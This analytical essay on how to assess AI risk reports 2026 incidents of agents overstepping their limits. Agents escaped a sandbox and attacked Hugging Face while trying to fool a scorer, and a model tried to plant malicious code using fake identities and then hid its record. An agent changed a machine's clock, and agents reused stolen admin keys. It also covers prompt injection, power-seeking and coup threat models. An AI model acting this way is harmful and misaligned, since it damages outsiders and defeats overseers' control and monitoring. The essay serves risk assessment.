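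In interviews reported in *Virologist Opinions*, some virologists questioned why AI would be better than nature at making pathogens more dangerous, when scientists cannot routinely do so themselves. They also questioned why an attacker would bother with AI, since biology already offers deadly options. The second objection is stronger, and it matches von Csefalvay's point about chemical weapons. The first rests on what scientists can do now, but people build design models to find things that scientists have not found.

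The two classes need different tests. Beginners are the right participants for testing a chat model, but they would probably get nothing from a powerful design model, so testing it with them would make it look harmless. A design model needs to be tested with specialists, to find out whether it helps them get a result sooner or get one they couldn't get before. This is hard to do safely, because a convincing success would mean producing a dangerous design.

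The classes are also converging, as Sandbrink expected. A chat model can operate a design program for a beginner who doesn't understand it, then help turn the design into laboratory work, which gives the beginner some access to the higher ceiling. Separate tests of the chat assistant and the design program would miss this, so if a product connects them, the test has to include both.

### When the finding is itself the hazard

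A design for a dangerous molecule is several difficult steps away from hurting anyone, but in some fields there are fewer steps. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, working separately and testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. Knowing about them would help an attacker, even one who had never used an AI system.

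The companies say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They had expected to take several years to move their own systems to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Knowing about the flaws is evidently not enough to exploit them, but nobody has told the public what else is needed.

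Anthropic had handled a similar discovery quite differently earlier in the year. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes in detail an attack on a proposed digital signature scheme and another on a simplified version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing was much less risky. The December results differed in what they could damage, and an assessor could not have predicted that from the type of task, which was cryptographic research both times.

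Secrecy also has drawbacks. Nobody has said publicly which standards are affected, or whether the flaws weaken them or break them outright. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the increasingly dire speculation that followed, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Secrecy may not last long either. If two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, a third could too. The companies oppose slowing such research, arguing that adversaries will make similar discoveries anyway. They have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but their near-simultaneous findings support the premise.

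Uplift testing works badly for discoveries like these. A comparison group cannot provide a useful baseline when nobody outside a few institutions is known to have the result, and the test itself creates the dangerous object. If the result leaked, whoever obtained it would also get the full benefit at once, without the fumbling that held back the novices in the laboratory. Assessors therefore need to decide who will see the results, and whom to warn, before they test a system that can make such discoveries.

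### Whether safety belongs to the model

All of this testing assumes that a model's contribution to harm is worth measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor raised a well-known objection in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay published in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in March 2024. They argue that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, and that the model usually has no information about that setting.

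Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The message may be an ordinary note about a deadline, because the harm is in the linked web page, which the criminal never has to show the model. A model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Biology is similar, because most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ones any biology student might ask. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, as email scanners do. Sandbrink proposes one such defence, which is to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

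This is a strong argument against relying on refusals, and later evidence supports it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to dual use, despite the models' safeguards. It is a much weaker argument against measuring capability. The setting determines how much harm a model's ability leads to, but the ability limits how much harm is possible. A route planner, for example, can't produce a working attack on a bank's software in any setting. Cullen (2024) makes a related point in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replying that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use.

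The limit is real but hard to locate. A test shows only what the testers manage to get out of a model, and a more skilful user may get more. An attacker can also combine models that each fall short alone. For a harm like phishing, volume can make up for modest ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning of new things attackers can do, which requires measuring capability. They also recommend judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and other technology. By this measure, they judged that the open models of early 2024 added little risk when used to search for software flaws. Two years later, Mythos Preview was producing working attacks, and open models were only months behind the best closed ones.

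Marginal risk has another weakness when models are released in quick succession. Suppose each of ten models makes a novice 20% more likely to succeed than the one before. No single increase looks alarming, but the tenth model makes success about six times as likely as it was with no model. California's law avoids this problem because its baseline excludes other such models. An assessor deciding whether to release one more model can reasonably ask what it adds to those already available, but also needs the comparison with no model, or the total risk will grow unmeasured.

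## Testing what the system does when it acts on its own

Uplift tests are designed to detect harm that a person wants to cause. A system that acts on its own can also do damage by accident, because it chooses the steps for carrying out an innocent task. For example, an agent told to free up space on an office computer might delete the only copy of the accounts.

Four conditions have to hold together for this to happen. The system must be capable of the damaging action, its affordances must put that action within reach, it must have some propensity to choose the action, and people must fail to stop it in time. A route planner can't delete anything, so nobody needs to study its propensities. For an agent that does have the necessary access, the chance of harm in a single run is

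h = a × s × m,

where a is the chance that the agent attempts something damaging, s is the chance that the attempt would work if nobody intervened, and m is the chance that nobody intervenes in time. If an agent attempts something damaging in one run in 1,000, half of the attempts would work, and people stop nine in ten of those, then one run in 20,000 ends in harm. An agent that customers run a million times a day would still cause harm about 50 times a day.

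The numbers s and m can rise together, because an agent skilled enough to break into a system may also be skilled enough to hide that it did so. An assessor who measures s with a strong model and m with a weak one could therefore get an estimate that is much too low.

### The autonomy that people grant

It is easier to find out how much freedom an agent has than how it will use it, because people decide the first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* follows an imaginary agent that helps someone study the economic effects of generative AI. The model, the tools and the request never change, but the user's role does. At level 1 the user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises a report on request. At level 3 the agent makes the plan and does the reading, and asks the user which topics to explore further. At level 5 the user watches, and can do little more than shut the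 agent down. The same agent could work at any level, which is why Feng and colleagues leave the choice to its developer. (Some researchers go further and argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.)

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at the oil company ExxonMobil, turns the distinction into a procedure. Each system gets one grade for what it can do and another for what the organisation lets it do. The capability grade sets a ceiling on the permission grade. Reviewers then consider how much damage the system could do, whether people could undo it and who would answer for it, and lower the permission until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, the team has to redesign the system. Zheng and colleagues object that the earlier scale offers no way to assess an agent's capabilities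 or the consequences of its mistakes. That criticism is fair, but their own procedure leaves the hardest step, deciding whether the risk is acceptable, to the company's existing questionnaires.

The table sets the two scales side by side.

| Level | The user's role | What the organisation permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who plans and leads the work | One bounded task each time a person calls the agent |
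| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | Advice only; people carry it out |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback and preferences | Action under supervision, with approval or a way to limit or undo mistakes |
| 4 | Approver, who decides only on consequential steps | Pursuit of a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Observer, who intervenes only in an emergency | Running operations under policies agreed beforehand |

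The levels on the two scales don't match. On the first scale, a level 2 agent does part of the work, while on the second it only gives advice, so a supplier who calls a product "level 2" has to say which scale they mean.

Neither scale measures whether an agent stays within its level. Feng and colleagues also count another AI agent as a possible user, so a group of agents that constantly asked one another for approval could score low for autonomy on their scale even if no person was involved. For judging loss of control, only a person's approval should count.

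### How long a task a system can finish

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

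The 27 hours are a person's working hours, and the model may finish much faster. They don't measure how long someone can safely leave a model alone. The figure also doesn't depend on what customers allow the model to do. A company could put a model with a 27-hour horizon into a chat window where it writes one reply and stops. We also can't infer from a long horizon how a model tends to behave, including whether it would break rules to finish a week's work.

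A model can also sometimes complete tasks longer than its horizon. Suppose, as a simplification, that its chance of success halves with every 27 hours added to a task. A single agent would finish a 270-hour task about once in 1,000 attempts, but if 1,000 agents tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be over 60%.

A model's propensity to misbehave when it has the chance must be tested separately from its capabilities. AISI calls this "a significantly harder scientific problem" than testing what models can do. The tester has to create an opportunity to misbehave that is harmless but looks real, and the model may notice that it is a test. In the summer of 2026, several organisations accidentally created real opportunities, which gave them evidence of propensity.

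### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Its 898 tasks apparently use the same flaws on which Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview. In each task, an agent had to attack a practice target through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden text as proof. OpenAI was testing the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it never meant to release. It had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

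OpenAI ran the test without several of the safeguards it gives customers, including classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an automatic reviewer that checks risky actions. The classifiers would have blocked the hacking that the test was supposed to measure. OpenAI relied instead on isolation, which was meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

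The isolation failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used an improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took some internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

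The agents didn't need to attack Hugging Face, even to cheat. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to work out the hidden text for any task. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check how they had got the text and fail them for cheating. They spent days looking for ways to fool this scorer, and that search led to the attack. OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so the agents could have simply handed in their answers.

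The two investigations disagree slightly about the agents' motive. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that about 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. METR's account better explains why the agents carried on after they had the answers. But METR had so much material that it left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

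OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In May it had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar activity in an earlier ExploitGym run, and they decided the run could continue. After an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, replaced it and restarted testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new board. They reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after another alert.

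OpenAI blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which persistent models were given impossible tasks and then received messages from other agents. There is good evidence that impossible tasks mattered. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

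It is harder to accept that this behaviour is "rare", because OpenAI's own review found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent was told to make a social media post show a particular time but had no proper way to set it. It took control of its machine to change the time, and the training process rewarded it for finishing the task. In one of the training runs behind the research model, this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

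METR's most worrying finding is that, once the agents had met one another, over 90% of the 533 already active on the board joined the attack. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. But one agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). The agent that had proposed the email obeyed, so the agents had a kind of approval process, though no person was involved in it.

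### Removing one factor at a time

To see what caused the intrusion, it helps to take away capability, autonomy and instruction in turn, leaving everything else as it was.

With much weaker models, some agents would probably still have tried to get out. On 8 May an agent in training, whose spreadsheet task depended on files it couldn't reach, tried and failed to get onto the internet. The July agents succeeded because they could find and combine previously unknown flaws. A much weaker model's attempts would most likely have left some strange entries in OpenAI's logs without reaching Hugging Face. Using a slightly weaker model would have given less protection, because when agents share their methods, the weaker ones can do some things that only the strongest could have worked out. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent reproduced a technique that the research model had already used, and ran commands on another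 Hugging Face server.

Less autonomy would probably have prevented the intrusion too. If a person had needed to approve every action outside an agent's own test machine, any attentive reviewer would have refused the first step towards Hugging Face. But Hugging Face alone recorded 17,600 actions in two and a half days, about five a minute around the clock, and no person could check them all properly. OpenAI's automatic reviewer might have kept up, and in preliminary experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. But OpenAI already knew those runs were bad, so the experiments provide little evidence of how often the reviewer would interrupt legitimate work. An approver also has to understand what is happening. The staff who investigated the June alert traced it to agents using a message board and still let the run continue.

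Nobody gave the agents a harmful instruction, so there was none to remove. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, though OpenAI has not published the exact wording (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Removing the hacking task would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since an agent doing office work has no reason to investigate a hacking test's scorer. But it would not have removed the underlying habit. The agent that tried to get out on 8 May was filling in a spreadsheet, and one that left a note on 12 May asking other agents for help was looking for a protein database file.

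OpenAI found that its production software and standing instructions can cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by more than 99%. The result is preliminary, and 1% of 700 agents is still seven. Most of the 700 also joined an attack that a few others had made possible, so cutting the number of willing agents may not reduce the damage proportionally.

The intrusion therefore depended on both capability and autonomy, but nobody asked for it, so a test of whether the models refuse requests to attack a company would have missed the danger. Removing the impossible tasks would also have removed most of the discussion on the board. Avoiding such tasks is sensible advice for people who run tests, but it is less useful to anyone selling an agent, because customers often set impossible tasks without knowing it.

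### A test with the internet switched on

In the Hugging Face case, the agents had to break out before they could harm anyone. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test from the same month in which the agents didn't have to break out, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools. AISI ran the test, a hacking challenge on a simulated network, 122 times with seven models, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

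In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Zheng and colleagues give a coding agent's changes to stored code as an example of an action people can undo. That is true inside one company, but if the maintainer had accepted this change, other people could have run the code before anyone removed it.

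Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. These rates are also rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

The programmer and blogger Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed internet access and turned off the classifiers. Those conditions are a good reason for testers to be more careful, but they don't explain why Mythos 5 behaved this way in a minority of runs, or why five models with the same access never did. AISI offers two further explanations, that it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone and that errors in some prompts made the challenge look impossible by permitted means. But in some runs the agent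 had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and still attacked outsiders.

The model may still have acted innocently, believing that the whole internet was part of the exercise. In August, AISI could not say how far the model had believed this. In October, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which reports a replay of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. But when testers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model may not have believed what AISI told it, but the result makes the innocent explanation much weaker. It also shows why an assessor can't measure propensity by asking a model what is right. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

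Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved, or better at recognising tests, and the replays can't fully separate the two.

AISI stresses that its set-up doesn't reflect how the public uses these models. That is reassuring about most products but less so about Mythos 5, because at least one of the test's unusual conditions also exists outside tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations, for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its generally available model.

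### Small models and ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases from that summer in which Claude models got into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic later counted four. It explains that in all of them the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models' conduct is easier to excuse than at Hugging Face, where agents wrote that they were going beyond their task, but the difference hardly matters to the owners of the systems. An assessor should therefore check what an agent can actually reach rather than rely on what its operators believe.

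In October Anthropic reported a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and while Anthropic's staff were using it for work. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

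In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Filling in a web form takes little skill, so even a much weaker model could have done it. An assessor who tests only a company's strongest model, assuming that weaker ones are safer, would miss this kind of harm.

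The table gives a rough judgement of whether each event would still have happened if one factor had been missing.

| Missing factor | Hugging Face intrusion | Attempt on the open-source project | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model's capability | Very unlikely | Possible, but probably cruder | Yes; a small model did it |
| Freedom to act without approval | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
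| An instruction to do harm | Yes; nobody gave one | Yes; nobody gave one | Yes; the action was unintended |

Capability had much more to do with how serious the events were than with whether an agent overstepped. Requiring a person's approval would probably have stopped all three events, provided the person read what the agent was about to do.

### What to build into a test

A test of a few hundred short, solvable tasks would probably have made the research model look safe. A tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000. Fewer runs are enough if the test concentrates on situations that make the behaviour more likely, such as impossible tasks, long time limits and the presence of other agents. Such a test overstates how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use, so the tester also needs some idea of how common those situations normally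 are.

The tester should run the system with its production safeguards, to see what customers would get today, and without them, to see how much depends on the safeguards. The second test matters if a customer can remove them. Failed attempts at harmful actions should also count, because the agent may succeed after its next upgrade.

People's response also needs testing because it determines m. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' actions had begun three days earlier. OpenAI took 12 days from the start of the July activity to make the connection between its agents and Hugging Face. Noticing a problem isn't enough, as the June alert shows, so a tester could plant an agent designed to misbehave in a closed network and time how long staff take to notice it, understand it and shut it down.

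### How far the incidents bear on catastrophe

None of these events came close to a catastrophe. No one is known to have died, and the agents had narrow aims, in most cases only to pass a test. The Hugging Face intrusion resembles the kinds of incident California's law covers, but it was far below the law's threshold for casualties or losses.

The agents also did little to resist people who got in their way. When Hugging Face revoked their access, several of those still running noted that it had stopped working, and some waited for it to return. One had earlier held back from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it kept using stolen credentials. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents reasoning about how to deceive people, as opposed to how to deceive automated checks. A lasting loss of human control would require systems that keep going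 when people try hard to stop them, and nobody reported that in July.

More worryingly, Axios reports that agents also read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent with a longer-term aim might have used these to stop people from monitoring it. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. This didn't require either model to plan for its own survival. Shutting down a misbehaving agent may therefore leave its work available to the next one, so people also have to find and remove whatever it left.

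Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the intrusion as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. That is a reasonable conclusion about what the models can do, but how much harm they would do is still unknown. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances. Finding out would require tests in which the only way to succeed appears to endanger lives.

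The incidents should still change an assessor's estimates. Before 2026, someone could reasonably doubt that capability, access, willingness and slow detection would come together outside a staged demonstration. All four have now been present in a real attack, at a company with more reason than most to watch for it. This makes serious accidents with autonomous agents much more plausible. It is weaker evidence about the risk of mass death, which would also depend on what the agents could reach. Forlini suggests a bank or a hospital as a worse target. The same conduct on a hospital's network could kill patients even if the agent's only aim was to pass a test.

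## Establishing who directs the system

Nobody told the agents of July 2026 to attack real companies, but many people think the greater danger comes from those who would give such an order. In their view, an obedient system is as dangerous as the person it obeys, so an assessor should look first at who directs it. The technology journalist Franzen (2026) takes this position in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. He thinks people are much more likely to send AI on destructive missions than AI is to set out to exterminate people, partly because he believes any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it.

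That belief is hard to reconcile with AISI's replays, in which Mythos 5 attacked even though it often identified attacking as harmful when asked. Franzen's main point doesn't depend on that belief. But whoever directs a system supplies only the aim, and a system with little relevant capability, such as a route planner, would barely help a would-be mass murderer.

Many systems also have too many people directing them for anyone to check them all. Each user of a chat assistant directs it. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a large scale, an assistant with 50 million users would have about 50 such users, and the good intentions of the others would not make those 50 less dangerous.

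### Carlsmith's three conditions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) argues in detail for worrying about the system itself. He describes three properties that together would make a system's attempts to gain power worth taking seriously. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at some task that brings real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or keeping power. A strategically aware system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off.

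AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it chooses its words to advance some objective of its own. A system that can only answer questions may still be planning in this sense, since the definition concerns how a system chooses its outputs, regardless of what else it can do.

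The combination matters because power helps with almost any objective. A system with all three properties and objectives that conflicted with people's would have a reason to acquire money or computing power and to stop people from taking them back. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup. He expects people to contain a system that doesn't seek power, because the power it already has limits the harm it can do and it won't fight to keep that power when they intervene.

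Carlsmith's argument starts with the possibility of building such systems. He adds that developers will have strong incentives to build them, that safe versions will be much harder to build than versions that merely look good enough to deploy, and that some deployed systems will seek power in very damaging ways. He then argues that this could grow until nearly everyone had permanently lost power, which would be an existential catastrophe. In April 2021 he put the chance of all this by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate highly unstable. His argument covers only power-seeking that nobody intended, and he says there are other reasons to worry about AI.

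### When a person supplies the planning

One reply to Carlsmith is that the machine doesn't need all three properties, because people can supply the long-term planning and the understanding of power. Suppose an intelligence agency has a system that is superb at propaganda and hacking but never sets its own goals. Officers decide whom to attack, when to act and when to hide, and the system does the skilled work. Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a much simpler weapon of this kind. Its makers supplied both the aims and the strategy.

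This reply establishes that an assessor can't rule a system safe by showing that it lacks goals or doesn't understand power. It also implies that the danger could arrive sooner than Carlsmith's argument suggests, if capability comes well before planning. That assumption has become more doubtful, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face already combined strong skills with a fair amount of planning.

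Carlsmith's own argument still holds, because a well-meaning director does not protect against a system that seeks power for itself. The reply also does not show that someone with a capable tool could permanently harm all of humanity. The tool would probably have to be extremely powerful, and by the time such a tool existed, systems acting on their own might be just as dangerous.

Carlsmith's analysis also covers a person and a machine working together, since the pair has all three properties. But the pair has weaknesses that a machine acting alone might not have. Police can arrest the person, and the person's dealings with the system may leave evidence. The person's limited attention also restricts how many systems they can direct at once.

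### A hostile outsider

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) helps to show how much attention a director needs to pay. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, using Claude Code to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

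Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort, mostly by choosing targets and approving each move to a more serious stage, such as using stolen credentials or deciding what data to keep. In one typical sequence, the AI worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same staff can run an operation five to ten times as large, so a shortage of human attention limits a hostile director much less than it used to.

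Anthropic bases its estimate on the pace and volume of requests and doesn't show the calculation. The share of work also doesn't measure uplift, since nobody knows how many of the targets the same group could have breached by hand. The AI often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up, including credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

The attackers kept the important approvals, so the system would count as supervised on a scale of autonomy. But approval makes a system safer only if the approver wants to prevent harm, so an assessor who reads that "a person approves every consequential step" needs to find out who that person is.

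The attackers hid from Claude who was directing it. They claimed to be employees of security firms running defensive tests, and they split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate. As in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, the incriminating information was outside the conversation. Anthropic eventually noticed the sustained activity, spent ten days mapping the operation, and banned accounts as it found them. It could do this because the attackers were using its own service.

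### A hijacked system

An attacker may not need to bring an AI system if the victim already has one. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's investigation. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's cryptocurrency wallets downloaded a tampered programming tool. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues. In September, they offered a second engineer a fake job and got malicious software onto his computer through a coding test. On 20 October, they used that computer and one of Binance's internal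 AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the wallets. By 3 November, around $2.85 billion of the money had been recovered or was out of the thieves' reach.

People disagreed about how much AI had contributed. The day after the theft, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, reported one commentator's prediction of a wave of AI hacking. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also blamed AI, saying that it was "just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026). Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were*, pointed to "vibe coding", or getting AI to write software. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal,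 who runs a security company, disagreed with the emphasis on the attackers' AI. He said the only new element was their use of the victim's AI, and that otherwise "none of it required a model".

Segal's account fits the timeline best. The prediction of a wave of AI hacking came before Binance had explained what happened. The first engineer was looking for an AI coding tool when he downloaded the tampered software, but a fake version of any popular program could have fooled him. Zhao may be right about hacking in general but wrong about this theft. It remains unclear whether the attackers could have reached the two developers without Binance's AI tool, and therefore whether the tool was essential to the largest theft of its kind or only a convenience.

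Binance was supposed to direct the tool, but the attackers did, because they controlled an employee's computer. The South Korean lawyer 이 (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, warns that confirming who has logged in doesn't confirm that the company allows what they are doing. He also describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document and the AI treats it as an order. For example, an assistant asked to summarise a supplier's letter might follow a hidden instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. He advises companies to grant permission to read separately from permission to make changes, and to do the same for drafting and sending messages. These limits still work when the AI has been fooled, but telling it to ignore outsiders may not.

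The loss was more than six times California's threshold, but the theft probably falls outside the state's definition of catastrophic risk because the thieves appear to have overseen the AI tool throughout.

### A lawful director with too much power

The person entitled to direct an AI system can also be the one who makes it dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, seize control of a country. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. AI that replaced them would remove this check. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each with a 90% chance of obeying an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%, whereas 20 copies of a perfectly obedient model would be certain to obey.

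Forethought identifies three ways in which AI could raise the risk. Leaders could replace staff with systems loyal only to them. Somebody could build in a secret loyalty that tests fail to detect, and the compromised systems could pass it on when they helped to design their successors. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves and use them to plan, develop weapons or break into military networks.

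Even if developers learn to make AI do exactly what they intend, the risk remains, because they could intend it to serve a small group. If they fail without realising it, a coup using these systems might succeed, but the systems might then take power for themselves. The person staging the coup would have had to trust the systems, and would have fewer people left to help control them.

This is a forecast about systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons design, and nobody has staged such a coup. The argument about obedience is more convincing than any date attached to it. Based on it, an assessor can already check how many people would have to cooperate before the system carried out a disastrous order. In one of Forethought's scenarios, military robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear guidance on which comes first. A tester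 could look for that gap before anyone tried to exploit it.

Someone who lawfully directs a system can also kill many people without meaning to. On 28 February 2026 an air strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* gives a reported toll of more than 120 children and says the US military has not officially acknowledged responsibility. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

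A Chinese summary of US press reports, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), says that Pentagon investigators blamed the strike on an Iranian primary school on flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The US had identified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

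The dispute is over Maven, an AI-enabled intelligence platform made by Palantir. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site. It also reports that retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

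All of these accounts could be true. Maven could have recommended the site and a person could have approved it, both relying on data that nobody had rechecked. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so this is only a possibility. If it is right, an assessor who knew who could order a strike would still not have known who was responsible for checking that the target was military. Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using AI this way would help only if it had access to records like the one from 2019.

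### No director in any useful sense

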